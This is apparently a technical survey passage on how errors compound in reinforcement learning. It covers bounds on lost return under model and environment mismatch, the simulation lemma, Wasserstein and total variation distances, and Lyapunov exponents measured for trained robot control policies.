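Wang and colleagues tested the ranking on an artificial task with linear dynamics. The next state was the sum of the state, the action and the noise, each multiplied by a fixed random matrix. Each coordinate of the starting state was a random number between 0 and 1. They trained a neural-network policy on 128 episodes with a horizon of 128 steps and no discount. For the test, they added a random vector of a chosen length either to the starting state or to the output of the transition function at every step. They then measured the gap between training and test reward.

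| Length of the added vector | Gap, starting state shifted | Gap, dynamics shifted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.481 | 11 |
| 10 | 0.477 | 451 |
| 100 | 0.659 | 8,260 |
| 1,000 | 0.532 | 73,300 |

The dynamics shift reduced reward far more than the starting shift did, as the theory predicts for all but very large ν. In a related experiment with no shift, the gap was between 0.47 and 0.55 for policies of varying smoothness, purely because the number of episodes was limited. Moving the start by 1,000, a thousand times the range of each starting coordinate, added nothing clearly measurable to that gap.

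Wang and colleagues don't report ν, but these numbers suggest that errors die out in their system. If the closed loop had preserved or amplified differences, the robot would have stayed 1,000 or more away from its training trajectory for the whole episode. The matrix that multiplies the state, rather than the policy, probably shrank the error. The policy's last layer was a softmax, which produces positive numbers that add up to 1, and actions that small can hardly cancel a displacement of 1,000.

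Even so, fading errors don't fully explain the result. In the bounds, the dynamics term is at most 128 times the starting-state term at this horizon, because each of the 128 later errors reduces the return by at most as much as an error at the start. The measured ratio at a shift of 1,000 is about 138,000, which doesn't contradict the bounds because they are only upper limits. But the return, as the paper defines it, includes the reward in the starting state, when the two trajectories were still 1,000 apart. The dynamics shift of the same length reduced the return by about 570 per step on average, so one would expect the starting shift to reduce it by a similar amount at step 0 alone. Perhaps the reward hardly depended on the direction of the shift. The paper doesn't describe the reward function, so the simulation is good evidence for which mismatch loses more reward, but poor evidence for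 how much more.

### When the policy sees the wrong thing

So far the policy has observed the state exactly. Lyu and colleagues add a third kind of mismatch for policies that work from camera images. Suppose that the test images have a new background or different colors. The encoder then produces somewhat different features from the same physical state, and ϱ is the largest distance between the features of the original image and those of the altered one. Their Theorem 2 limits the lost return to

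λ·ζ Σ γᵗ(νᵗ − 1)/(ν − 1) + λ·ε Σ γᵗνᵗ + L_r2·L_π1·ϱ·(1 − γᵀ⁺¹)/(1 − γ).

The first two terms are the same as before, except that λ replaces L_r because the reward may now depend on the action as well as the state. Here λ = L_r1 + L_r2·L_π1·L_φ, where L_r1 and L_r2 are the reward's sensitivities to the state and to the action. The third term is the reward lost to misperception. It doesn't contain ν, so according to the theorem a perception error never compounds. At γ = 0.99, it reduces total discounted reward by at most 100 times its effect on a single step's reward.

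That is too optimistic for a robot that acts on what it sees. The proof compares the reward for the correct action with the reward for the altered action in the same state, along one fixed sequence of states. On a real robot, the altered action leads to a different next state. In Walker2D, for example, the reward depends on the action only through a small penalty for large torques, so L_r2 is small, and the third term stays small even if a distracting background makes the robot stumble.

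The recursion from the previous section is easy to repair. Misperception changes the action by at most L_π1·ϱ, and this changes the next state by at most L_t2·L_π1·ϱ. Therefore

dₜ₊₁ ≤ ν·dₜ + ζ + L_t2·L_π1·ϱ.

A perception error acts like extra mismatch in the dynamics, and its effect grows or fades with ν in the same way. With L_t2 = 0.1, L_π1 = 0.8 and ϱ = 0.1, the extra disturbance is 0.008 per step, eight times the ζ of 0.001 used above. At ν = 0.95, this disturbance can keep the two robots 0.16 apart indefinitely. At ν = 1.05, it alone raises the bound on their divergence to about 21 after 100 steps.

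Lyu and colleagues conclude that ϱ is the quantity to reduce, since they regard ε and ζ as beyond the designer's control. They checked this on the DMControl Generalization Benchmark, where a policy trains on simulated control tasks against a plain background and is then tested with changed colors or with videos playing behind the robot. For six learning algorithms, they measured how much the altered images changed the features and the actions. DrQ, which is known to generalize poorly, generally had the largest changes in both on the walking task and on a task that involves spinning an object with a finger. SODA, SVEA and PIE-G, which generalize well, had small changes on most tasks.

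A task in which the walker only has to stand still fit the pattern less well. With strongly altered colors and with the harder videos, DrQ's features changed less than those of stronger methods, but its actions changed more. Lyu and colleagues attribute this to a less smooth policy. On the walking task with altered images, the largest ratio of squared action change to squared feature change was 24 for DrQ and 7.8 for PIE-G, so actions changed at most about 4.9 and 2.8 times as much as features. On the standing task with the easier videos, DrQ had smaller changes than SVEA in both features and actions, and scored higher, 873 to 795.

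Lyu and colleagues suggest that the change in action is a better guide than the change in features, partly because each algorithm's encoder has its own scale. The repaired recursion supports this, since the disturbance it adds is the change in action multiplied by L_t2. But the experiment can't show whether perception errors compound, because the researchers altered only the images in trajectories they had recorded, and the wrong actions never moved the robot.

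An older experiment measured the effects of disturbances over whole episodes. In *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Ballas and Pineau (2018) trained policies for a simulated arm that throws a ball into a box. With 100 training seeds, each of which fixes the random start of an episode, the average return was about −50. Adding random noise with a variance of 0.2 to every observation lowered it to −94. Multiplying the starting state by 20 had almost no effect (−50.3), and multiplying it by 100 lowered the return only to −59. The observation noise, which recurred at every step, therefore did more harm than the changes to the starting state, though the two disturbances have different scales, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

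### Starting states that training never covered

In the same experiment, the variety of the training episodes mattered more than the size of the shift. A policy trained on a single seed scored −101 even when the starting states were not widened, while one trained on five seeds scored −53. The bounds on lost return don't account for this variety, because they depend on the distance between the training and test starts but not on whether the policy learned anything useful about the region in between.

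*Implicit Bias of Policy Gradient in Linear Quadratic Control* (Razin, Alexander et al., 2024) studies linear systems in which the task is to bring the state to zero. In the simplest one, the next state is the current state plus the action, so the best controller always outputs the negative of the state and reaches zero in one step. Suppose the state has two coordinates and every training episode starts at (1, 0). The controller initially outputs zero for every state, and training adjusts it step by step to reduce the cost.

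The controller learns to cancel the first coordinate perfectly. But the second coordinate is zero in every state it meets in training, so training never changes its response to that coordinate. If a test starts at (0, 1), the controller outputs zero and the state stays at (0, 1) throughout the episode. Razin and colleagues prove more generally that the learned controller does not respond to any direction at right angles to all the states met in training.

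The learned controller and the ideal one have the same training return and the same Lipschitz constants (L_t1, L_t2 and L_π1 are all 1), so ν is 2 for both. After ten steps, the bound allows a starting difference of 1 to grow to 1,024 with either controller. But the ideal controller removes the difference at once, while the learned one never removes it if it lies along the second coordinate. Neither the training return nor the bound distinguishes the two controllers.

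The gap shrinks if the system carries the state into new directions during training. Razin and colleagues construct a system that moves the state from one coordinate axis to the next at every step, so training covers every axis even though it always begins on the same one. With five coordinates and 20-step episodes, the trained controller's excess cost from unfamiliar starts is at most 10 percent of that of a controller that ignores the new directions. With 100-step episodes, it is at most 0.6 percent. In their experiments with nonlinear systems and neural networks, policies also extrapolated to new starting states.

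Experiments with large robot models suggest the same conclusion. A *vision-language-action model* takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) compares two versions of one such model, OpenVLA, trained in a simulator to pick up and place objects. One version learned by imitating 16,000 demonstrations, and the other by reinforcement learning after a short warm-up on 140. The two performed about equally well under training conditions. The reinforcement-learning version did better when the robot started in an unfamiliar pose, when the objects started in unfamiliar positions, and when an object moved partway through the task.

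Liu and colleagues attribute this result to the wider range of states that trial and error covered. The imitating model was trained only on a motion planner's tidy paths, and it continued its movement even when it was in the wrong position. Their evidence is mostly a plot of the training trajectories, so the explanation is plausible but unproven.

Larger and newer models are still sensitive to where they start. *ManiUnit* (2026), a benchmark of robot manipulation skills, tested four policies after changing the robot's initial joint angles. π0.5, a model pretrained on data from many different robots, kept about two-thirds of its usual success rate, while the other three kept between 22 and 38 percent of theirs. *ManiUnit* suggests that broader coverage of starting states would help, but coverage was not the only difference between π0.5 and the other policies, which began with untrained action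 networks. In *MolmoSpaces* (2026), the success of π0.5 also declined as the starting joint angles moved away from the default in its training data.

More training doesn't help if it never reaches the relevant states. In *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt* (2026), swapping the starting positions of two objects changed both the best approach path and the best order of grasping. Neither the original imitation policy nor the corrections that reinforcement learning added to it could recover. *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains more generally that a program with unlimited data learns to solve its training task, but good performance may be impossible for any learning algorithm if the test begins in sufficiently different states.

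A robot can also drift into unfamiliar states. *RoboRecover* (2026) tested six policies that each succeeded at least 85 percent of the time from a common benchmark's standard starting positions. It then replayed sequences of actions that had taken the robot off course, and let each policy continue from there with the same task and instruction. From these off-course states, the best policy succeeded 64 percent of the time.

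## Why do some bounds grow exponentially with time and others only linearly?

Bounds for the same pair of environments can grow at different rates because they measure the mismatch differently. The exponential bounds limit the distance between the training and test robots, which can double many times. The linear bounds limit the probability that the two robots are in different states, however far apart those states are. That probability grows at most linearly and can't exceed 1.

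### The simulation lemma

Suppose the environment has finitely many states, such as the squares of a board. For each state and action, the training and test environments each have a probability for every possible next state. The *total variation distance* between the two sets of probabilities is half the sum of their absolute differences. In Ng and Jordan's example, one probability rises from 1/3 to 0.34 and the other falls from 2/3 to 0.66. Each changes by 0.0067, so the absolute differences add up to 0.0133 and the total variation distance is 0.0067. The *probability mismatch* ε_P is the largest sum of absolute differences for any state and action, which is twice the largest total variation distance.

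In 2002, Kearns and Singh proved the first bound of this kind and named it the simulation lemma. They were designing a program that explores an unknown environment and builds a model of it, and they needed to know how accurate the model must be for its predicted returns to be reliable. Their model corresponds to the training environment in this report, and their real environment to the test environment.

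Their version requires each of the model's transition probabilities to be within α of the true one. The proof sets aside paths that include a transition with a probability of √α or less, because such paths contribute little to the return. On any other path, the model's probability for each transition is between 1 − √α and 1 + √α times the true one, so its probability for a whole path of T steps is between (1 − √α)ᵀ and (1 + √α)ᵀ times the true one. These bounds are exponential in T, but a smaller α offsets the growth. For 100 steps, the upper factor is 2.7 when α is 0.0001 and 1.1 when α is 0.000001. The required accuracy therefore rises as a power of the horizon, not exponentially, and it also rises with the number of states.

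Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, set out the version now in common use, which limits ε_P and has a shorter proof. Let V(s) be the expected return from state s in the training environment and V′(s) the expected return from the same state in the test environment, with the same policy and with rewards between 0 and 1. A return is the present reward plus γ times the return from the next state, u, so

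V(s) = r(s) + γ Σ P(u|s)·V(u) and V′(s) = r(s) + γ Σ P′(u|s)·V′(u).

P and P′ are the next-state probabilities under the policy, and the sums run over all states u. Subtracting the second equation from the first and rearranging gives

V(s) − V′(s) = γ Σ [P(u|s) − P′(u|s)]·V(u) + γ Σ P′(u|s)·[V(u) − V′(u)].

The sum containing P − P′ is the effect of one step with the wrong probabilities. At worst, a probability of ε_P/2 moves from a state with the highest possible return, 1/(1 − γ), to a state with a return of zero, which loses ε_P/(2(1 − γ)). The other sum is an average of the differences in return one step later, so it is at most D, the largest such difference over all states. Therefore D ≤ γε_P/(2(1 − γ)) + γD, and solving for D gives

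D ≤ γε_P/(2(1 − γ)²).

This bound has no Lipschitz constant and holds even when the reward jumps or the episode ends early, such as when a walker falls. The distance-based bounds do not cover these cases.

The *effective horizon*, 1/(1 − γ), is roughly the number of steps over which rewards still matter. At γ = 0.99, it is 100 steps. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes the loss as growing with the square of this horizon, while *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, 2024) describes a bound of the same form as linear. Both descriptions are correct because the maximum possible return is proportional to the horizon, so a loss that grows quadratically grows only linearly as a share of that maximum.

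Even without exponential growth, the bound can be useless. At γ = 0.99, no return can exceed 100, but the bound on the lost return is 99 for ε_P = 0.02 and 495 for ε_P = 0.1.

### Counting lost probability only once

The recursive proof gives too large a bound because it counts the same probability repeatedly. If 1 percent of the probability goes to a wrong state at every step, the proof adds up these losses, and the total passes 100 percent after 100 steps. Lobel and Parr instead track how much probability the two environments still share.

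For each state, take the smaller of the two environments' probabilities of being there at step t. The sum of these over all states is the *overlap*, which equals 1 minus the total variation distance. From any given state, the two sets of next-state probabilities overlap by at least 1 − ε_P/2. So of the probability that the environments share at one step, they still share at least that fraction at the next. Both start in the same state, with an overlap of 1, and after t steps

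overlap ≥ (1 − ε_P/2)ᵗ.

(One line of the printed proof has a maximum over states where the argument needs a minimum, but the result is correct.)

If random draws from two distributions are paired so that they agree as often as possible, they differ with probability equal to the total variation distance between the distributions. *Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (2026) uses this standard fact in its proofs. With ε_P = 0.02, two robots in the same state can therefore move together with probability at least 0.99 per step. The chance that they stay together for 100 steps is at least 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent.

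The next table shows the upper limit on the total variation distance for ε_P = 0.02.

| Step | Adding up the losses | Tracking the overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.096 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 0.395 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.634 |
| 200 | 2.00 | 0.866 |
| 500 | 5.00 | 0.993 |

To turn this into lost return, assume the worst about the probability that the environments no longer share, namely that it earns 1 per step in training and nothing in the test. The loss is then at most

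Σ γᵗ[1 − (1 − ε_P/2)ᵗ] = 1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − ε_P/2)).

For ε_P = 0.02, the new bound is 49.7 instead of 99, and for ε_P = 0.1 it is 83.2 instead of 495. The improvement nearly disappears when ε_P/2 is much smaller than 1 − γ. At ε_P = 0.0002, for example, the new bound is 0.98 and the old one is 0.99.

Without a discount, the loss over an episode of H steps is at most H − (2/ε_P)(1 − (1 − ε_P/2)ᴴ). The recursion gives a bound of ε_P·H(H − 1)/4. At ε_P = 0.02, the two bounds are nearly equal for 10 steps (0.44 and 0.45). For 1,000 steps, the length of a Walker2D episode, they are 900 and 4,995, and the second is nearly five times the maximum return.

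Lobel and Parr prove that no better bound is possible from ε_P alone, using an example with two states, one that gives a reward of 1 per time step and one that gives none. In the training environment, a robot that starts in the rewarding state stays there forever, for a return of 100. In the test environment, it moves to the other state with probability ε_P/2 at each time step and then stays there. With ε_P = 0.02, its expected return drops to 50.3, and the drop exactly equals the bound. A walking robot with a 1 percent chance of falling at each time step would be in the same position, and would fall after 0.8 seconds on average.

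### Why instability doesn't matter here

The recursion for the state divergence, dₜ₊₁ ≤ ν·dₜ + ζ, also explains the linear growth. Once the policy is fixed, each environment is a *Markov chain*, a random process whose next state depends only on the present one. Rudolf, Smith and Quiroz (2024), in *Perturbations of Markov Chains*, note that total variation is the Wasserstein distance when any two different states are exactly 1 apart. No dynamics can push two states further apart than that, so the growth factor ν is at most 1, even if the robot is unstable. With ν = 1 and a one-step mismatch of ζ = ε_P/2, the bound grows linearly, by ε_P/2 per step. Rudolf and Schweizer (2015), in *Perturbation theory for Markov chains via Wasserstein distance*, note that other distances have no such general limit on the growth factor.

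The growth factor can also be below 1 on the same scale. Suppose the next-state probabilities from any two states overlap by at least 5 percent, so that robots that have separated have at least a 5 percent chance of meeting again at each step. Then, by a theorem of Rudolf and colleagues, the total variation distance at ε_P = 0.02 never exceeds 0.01/0.05 = 0.2. Lobel and Parr's two-state example is the opposite extreme because the robot can never return.

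### Different starting distributions

Lobel and Parr start both environments in the same state, but the overlap argument extends easily to different starting distributions. If the total variation distance between these is κ, the overlap begins at 1 − κ instead of 1, and after t steps it is at least (1 − κ)(1 − ε_P/2)ᵗ. The limit on the lost return becomes

1/(1 − γ) − (1 − κ)/(1 − γ(1 − ε_P/2)).

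If only the starting distribution has changed, the return can fall by at most κ/(1 − γ), which is 10 out of 100 when κ = 0.1. If the dynamics have also changed, with ε_P = 0.02, the same κ raises the limit on the loss from 49.7 to 54.8.

For a robot, though, κ is rarely small. If Walker2D's eighteen starting coordinates vary uniformly and independently, each over a range 0.01 wide, then shifting one range by 0.002 in the test leaves an 80 percent overlap, and κ is 0.2. Shifting all eighteen by 0.002 reduces the overlap to 0.8¹⁸, less than 2 percent, and raises κ above 0.98. Tilting the torso by 0.02 radians leaves no overlap, so the limit on lost return is the full 100, although so small a tilt would hardly affect a decent policy's return.

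### When physics is almost deterministic

The same problem is worse for the dynamics. Walker2D's physics engine is deterministic, and Fan and Ramadge (2020) point out in *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* that the total variation distance between two deterministic predictions is 1 whenever they differ. If the test floor has slightly more friction, the next states differ whenever a foot slides. Then ε_P is 2, its largest possible value, and even the tight bound allows a loss of 99 out of 100. It allows the same loss whether the friction has changed by 0.01% or doubled.

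Noise can make the bound useful, but only if there is a lot of it. Suppose the state is a single number, the two environments' predicted next states always differ by 0.001, and both environments add normally distributed noise. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.001, the total variation distance is 0.38 and the tight bound is 97. A standard deviation of 0.05 lowers the bound to 44. Lowering it to 3.8 takes a standard deviation of 1, which is a thousand times the mismatch and more noise than most robots could walk with.

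Total variation distance can also be as large as 1 when the returns are exactly correct for every policy, as *Dual-Frontier* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows. This can happen, for example, when the environments differ only in a coordinate that affects neither the reward nor the other coordinates.

### Measuring how far probability has to move

The Wasserstein distance depends on how far apart the states are. It is the smallest average distance between paired random draws from two distributions, over all ways of pairing them. Running both environments on the same noise is one such pairing, so the Wasserstein distance is never larger than the average state divergence. A poor pairing, such as using ξ in one environment and 1 − ξ in the other, can increase the average divergence but not the Wasserstein distance.

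Asadi and colleagues compare the two distances in an example where the real environment randomly adds or subtracts one number and the model randomly adds or subtracts another. If those numbers are 1 and 1.001, the total variation distance from the same starting state is 1, but the Wasserstein distance is 0.001.

Their multi-step bound is the geometric sum already described, with Δ as the largest Wasserstein distance between the two environments' next-state distributions for any state and action. From the same starting distribution and with the same n actions, the final distributions differ by at most

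Δ(1 + K̄ + K̄² + … + K̄ⁿ⁻¹),

where K̄ is the smaller of the two environments' Lipschitz constants. Small displacements now count as small, but K̄ can exceed 1, and then the bound grows exponentially.

Only one environment needs a small constant because, as with the state divergence, the imaginary robot in the proof can follow either environment's dynamics. The bound in *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* (2026) contains only the true environment's constant, while *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) assumes only that the learned model is smooth. Training a very smooth model can prevent exponential growth, but the bound may still be too large to be useful if the smoothness makes the model less accurate. Suppose the real environment stretches a distance of 1 between two states to 1.05, while the model shrinks it to 0.95. The model must then be wrong by at least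 0.05 at one of the two states. With Δ = 0.05 and K̄ = 0.95, the bound levels off at 0.05/(1 − 0.95) = 1, which is the full distance between the states.

Δ must also bound the mismatch at every state, which can be impossible even in very simple systems. Rudolf and colleagues consider a state that shrinks by a fixed fraction at each step and then receives noise. If it shrinks by 5 percent in one environment and 6 percent in the other, the mismatch is 1 percent of the current state, which has no upper limit if the state can be any number. Rudolf and Schweizer therefore divide the mismatch at each state by a weight that is larger for more remote states. The bound then stays finite as long as the test environment seldom visits remote states.

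### From fixed actions to a policy

Asadi and colleagues' bound does not apply directly to a policy, because a policy reacts to the state. In the earlier example with L_t1 = 0.97, L_t2 = 0.1 and L_π1 = 0.8, the constant for fixed actions is 0.97, and a one-step mismatch of 0.001 can never add up to more than about 0.033. When the policy chooses the actions, the growth factor is 1.05 and the bound grows exponentially. On real machines, reacting to the state often keeps errors smaller than fixed actions would. A walking robot that replays a fixed list of torques soon falls over, while a good policy keeps it upright.

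Fan and Ramadge derive a bound that includes the policy. If the policy chooses actions at random around an average, their growth factor η also depends on how much the spread of the actions changes with the state. For a deterministic policy, η equals ν. Their discounted total variation bound is always finite, while the Wasserstein version requires γη to be below 1, just as the bounds on lost return require γν to be below 1.

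They also conclude that shorter time steps reduce the error, because η approaches 1 as the steps shrink. This is true if γ stays the same, but then the effective horizon also shrinks. Halving Walker2D's time step at γ = 0.99 cuts the horizon from 0.8 seconds to 0.4. Keeping the horizon at 0.8 seconds requires raising γ to about 0.995, which leaves the largest tolerable growth per second unchanged at about 3.5-fold.

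### Why learned models compound errors so badly

Programs that learn a model of their environment and plan with it are known for compounding errors, even though the error bound in the simulation lemma grows only linearly relative to the maximum return. Jiang suggests the reason is that engineers train their models to reduce a different kind of error from the one in the lemma.

The lemma requires a small total variation distance. In theory, one can get this by choosing, from models that give probabilities for the next state, the one that makes the recorded transitions most likely. With enough data and a suitable family of models, this reduces the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, another measure of the difference between two distributions. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance is at most the square root of half that divergence. For example, a divergence of 0.0002 guarantees a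 total variation distance of at most 0.01. The error needs to be small only on average over the states and actions that the policy encounters, provided the training data cover them.

Most learned models predict a single next state and are trained to minimize its distance from the real one. The total variation distance can then be 1 no matter how close the prediction is, as with the deterministic physics of a simulator. Jiang cites a 2017 study by Talvitie in which models of raw images produced images that the real system could never generate, and errors often accumulated badly afterward. A model with a small total variation error would, most of the time, produce images that the real system could generate.

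Jiang offers this only as one possible explanation and reports no new experiments. The explanation fits the comparison of learned simulators for the ANYmal D robot, in which the simulator with the smaller error after one step had a far larger error after seven seconds.

Models trained on distance do sometimes work, and Jiang attributes this to smoothness. If the expected return is Lipschitz, meaning that two states a distance d apart differ in return by at most L·d, then the lost return is at most γL/(1 − γ) times the average one-step distance between the predicted and real states. This bound also looks linear in the effective horizon, but L can contain the exponential growth. If only the growth factor ν and the reward's sensitivity L_r are known, the smallest L that can be guaranteed is L_r/(1 − γν). With L_r = 1 and γ = 0.99, this value rises from 17 at ν = 0.95 to 198 at ν = 1.005, and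 no finite L can be guaranteed once γν reaches 1. Substituting this L into Jiang's bound gives exactly the dynamics term from the previous section.

Jiang's version helps when the return is smoother than ν implies, for example because the policy corrects errors that would grow according to ν. In the standard linear control problem with quadratic cost, the return is quadratic in the state and therefore smooth. Fan and Ramadge doubt that the return is smooth in general. A slight nudge to a robot's leg may make the robot fall and lose all its later reward, so L may be enormous near the point of falling.

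Short model runs often last fewer than ten steps, according to Luo and colleagues. Fan and Ramadge analyze a method that starts these runs from states recorded in the real environment. Their bound replaces one of the two factors of 1/(1 − γ) with 1/(1 − β), where β is a smaller discount for the short runs. With γ = 0.99 and β = 0.9, that factor falls from 100 to 10, and the Wasserstein bound stays finite for growth factors up to about 1.11 instead of 1.01.

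*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) obtains linear growth in another way, by limiting how far a model's prediction can move in one step. The model predicts the change in the state, and a technique called layer normalization rescales its internal features to a fixed size, which gives each predicted change a maximum length. After H steps, the average prediction can be at most H times that length from the starting state. This limit doesn't guarantee that the predictions are accurate, but in the paper's experiments, normalization also considerably reduced compounding errors over long runs.

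All these bounds add up the one-step errors as if none canceled out, which Rudolf and colleagues identify as a basic weakness of the approach. The table compares the main bounds.

| What one measures | Main assumption | Growth | Suitable systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation distance | Next-state probabilities differ by at most ε_P in total | At most linear, and never above 1 | Separate states, or noise much larger than the mismatch |
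| Wasserstein distance with fixed actions | One-step distance of at most Δ, and a Lipschitz constant K̄ for one environment | Exponential if K̄ > 1, linear if K̄ = 1, levels off if K̄ < 1 | Smooth motion with actions planned in advance |
| State divergence with a policy | One-step mismatch of at most ζ, and a growth factor ν that includes the policy | Exponential if ν > 1, linear if ν = 1, levels off if ν < 1 | Smooth motion under a smooth policy |
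| Lost return | Expected return with a Lipschitz constant L | Linear in the effective horizon if L stays fixed | Linear control, and tasks in which a small slip loses little reward |

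## Do trained policies really amplify tiny differences?

Trained policies do amplify tiny differences in many simulated tasks, though far more slowly than the worst-case bounds allow. The growth factor ν has to cover the most sensitive state the robot could reach. To measure sensitivity along the path a trained robot actually takes, researchers use the *Lyapunov exponent*, the average exponential rate at which two nearly identical trajectories separate.

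### What the exponent measures

Take two copies of a robot with the same policy and the same physics, and start them a tiny distance apart. If the distance grows in proportion to e^(λt), where t counts the steps, then λ is the Lyapunov exponent. At λ = 0.16 the distance grows by about 17 percent per step, and at λ = −0.16 it shrinks by about 15 percent. The largest exponent is, in full,

λ₁ = lim(t→∞) lim(ŝ₀→s₀) (1/t) ln(‖ŝₜ − sₜ‖ / ‖ŝ₀ − s₀‖),

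where s and ŝ are the states of the two copies. The inner limit makes the starting difference so small that the copies stay close together for the whole run, and the outer limit averages over a long run. Since no step can stretch a distance by more than ν, λ₁ is never above ln ν.

A state with N coordinates has N exponents. The closed loop stretches a tiny ball of starting states in some directions and squeezes it in others, so the ball becomes an ellipsoid, and each exponent is the growth rate of one axis. The largest exponent determines how fast the ellipsoid lengthens, and the sum of the exponents determines how fast its volume changes. With exponents of 0.16 and −0.5, for example, the longer axis is five times its original length after ten steps, but the area is only 3 percent of what it was.

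Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, sort closed loops by these two signs. If the largest exponent is negative, nearby trajectories converge and the loop is *stable*. If the largest exponent and the sum are both positive, the loop is *unstable*. If the largest exponent is positive but the sum is negative, they call the loop *chaotic*, meaning that nearby trajectories separate exponentially but stay within a limited region. But the signs alone don't prove chaos. A pendulum with friction, balanced exactly upright, has a positive exponent and a negative sum, yet after a nudge it falls and comes to rest.

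Calculating the exponent directly from two trajectories would underestimate it. A difference of 10⁻⁴ that grows at 0.16 per step reaches 1 after 58 steps and then can't grow much further, so the average over 1,000 steps would be only about 0.009. Young and Pugeault therefore use a method that Benettin and colleagues published in 1980. They add a difference of 10⁻⁴ along each coordinate of the state, run the system for ten steps, record how much each difference has grown, and rescale it to its original size. They repeat this 100 times and average the logarithms of the growth. In each round they also keep the differences at right angles to one another, because otherwise all of them would line up with the fastest-growing direction and only the largest exponent could be measured.

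### Seven simulated tasks

Young and Pugeault took their tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard collection of simulated control problems. Three tasks are simple, with four coordinates each: moving a point mass to a target, balancing a pole on a cart, and swinging the pole up before balancing it. The other four have eighteen coordinates each. In three of them, a two-legged walker much like Walker2D has to stand, walk or run. In the fourth, a cheetah-like robot has to run.

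They trained policies with three algorithms. SAC and TD3 learn from recorded experience, while Dreamer V3 learns a model of the environment and trains the policy on trajectories the model predicts. Three training runs for each combination produced 63 policies. They calculated each policy's exponents over 1,000 steps from 20 starting states. The simulators contain no randomness, so all the growth came from the initial difference.

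For comparison, they measured a controller that takes no action, and its largest exponent was zero in every task. One would expect this of the walker, which falls and lies still without motor power. If it starts a millimeter further along the floor, it ends up lying a millimeter further along, so the difference neither grows nor shrinks. For the same reason, no policy can bring a trained walker's largest exponent below zero as long as the physics and the policy ignore horizontal position.

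On the three simple tasks, SAC and TD3 had negative exponents, so they corrected small differences. Dreamer V3's exponents were slightly positive, between 0.015 and 0.033, and its cart and pole kept moving within a region of high reward instead of settling at a point. On the walker and cheetah tasks, the largest exponent was positive for all three algorithms, while the sum of the exponents was negative. Dreamer V3's largest exponents were 0.169 for standing, 0.161 for walking, 0.135 for running and 0.034 for the cheetah.

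So the body amplifies differences when the policy controls it, but not when it is passive. Young and Pugeault attribute this to the reward, which favors one fixed state in the simple tasks but constrains only a few quantities, such as height and speed, for a walker. The reward can't be the whole explanation, because Dreamer V3 amplified differences on the simple tasks with the same rewards as SAC and TD3.

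An exponent of 0.161 means growth of 17.5 percent per step. That is tiny compared with the guaranteed growth factors in the thousands, but still much too fast for a long prediction.

### How soon do the trajectories separate?

In one example, Young and Pugeault ran a SAC policy on the walker from starting states that differed only in the torso angle, which they changed by 0.0005 degrees in either direction. The runs had clearly separated after about 50 steps.

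An exponent of 0.16 gives a similar time scale, since a difference of 10⁻⁴ reaches 1 in ln(10,000)/0.16, or about 58 steps. But the angle in the example is only 0.0000087 radians, which would grow to 0.026 by step 50 and reach 1 at step 73. The difference in the example therefore grows somewhat faster than an exponent of 0.16 predicts. This is possible because the exponent is an average, and growth over any particular 50 steps can be higher. Growth also depends on the policy. *GIFT* (Young and Pugeault, 2026) measured an exponent of only 0.066 for SAC on a newer version of the same walking task. At that rate, the same change in angle would take 176 steps to reach 1.

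With an exponent of 0.16, a starting error of 10⁻⁴ grows to 1 in 58 steps. If the dynamics instead differ by 10⁻⁴ at each step, and these differences never cancel, the divergence reaches 1 in 47 steps.

At such rates even rounding errors matter. An error of 10⁻¹⁶, about the precision of ordinary computer arithmetic, reaches 1 after 230 steps. *Sharing Structure, Not Decisions* (2026) describes this effect in a simulation of a robot arm folding cloth. Rounding alone changed the final fold 92 percent as much as making the solver's error tolerance ten times stricter did. So in a chaotic task, two identical environments run on the same random draws can produce different trajectories if the computer adds up its numbers in a different order.

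### When the return becomes jagged

Positive exponents make the state unpredictable. Whether they make the return unpredictable as well depends on the discount, as Wang, Herbert and Gao (2023), in *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization*, show. If

λ₁ < −ln γ,

then the return is Lipschitz at the starting state, so a small change in the start can change the return only in proportion. (This is the condition γν < 1 from the bounds on lost return, with the measured growth e^λ₁ in place of ν.) If λ₁ is larger, the return can be *fractal*, meaning that it remains jagged however closely one zooms in. The same holds for the return as a function of the policy's parameters.

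In one of the paper's examples, the state is a number between −1 and 1. Each step multiplies it by a factor above 1, say 1.175, until it reaches the edge, where it stays. The penalty at each step is the state's distance from zero. A system that starts exactly at zero stays there and incurs no penalty, but one that starts at 0.0001 reaches the edge after 58 steps and then incurs a penalty of 1 per step. With γ = 0.99, its total discounted penalty is about 60 out of a possible 100. Starting ten thousand times closer to zero, at 10⁻⁸, only doubles the delay, and the total is still 34.

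A starting difference d takes about ln(1/d)/λ₁ steps to grow to full size. By then, discounting has reduced the value of everything that follows to a fraction d^α, where α = −ln γ/λ₁, so the difference in return is at most a constant times d^α. At γ = 0.99, −ln γ is 0.01005. All seven of Dreamer V3's values of λ₁ exceed this, including the lowest, 0.0149 for the cartpole swing-up, so α is below 1 for each. For its walking policy, α is 0.062, and halving the limit on the change in return would require reducing the starting error by a factor of about 68,000, whereas halving the error would be enough if the return were smooth.

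This is a worst case, and Wang, Herbert and Gao give exceptions. If the cost is the same in every state, the return is smooth no matter how chaotic the motion is. The return is also smooth over any finite number of steps if the dynamics are differentiable, although it can be so steep that in practice it hardly differs from a return that isn't smooth.

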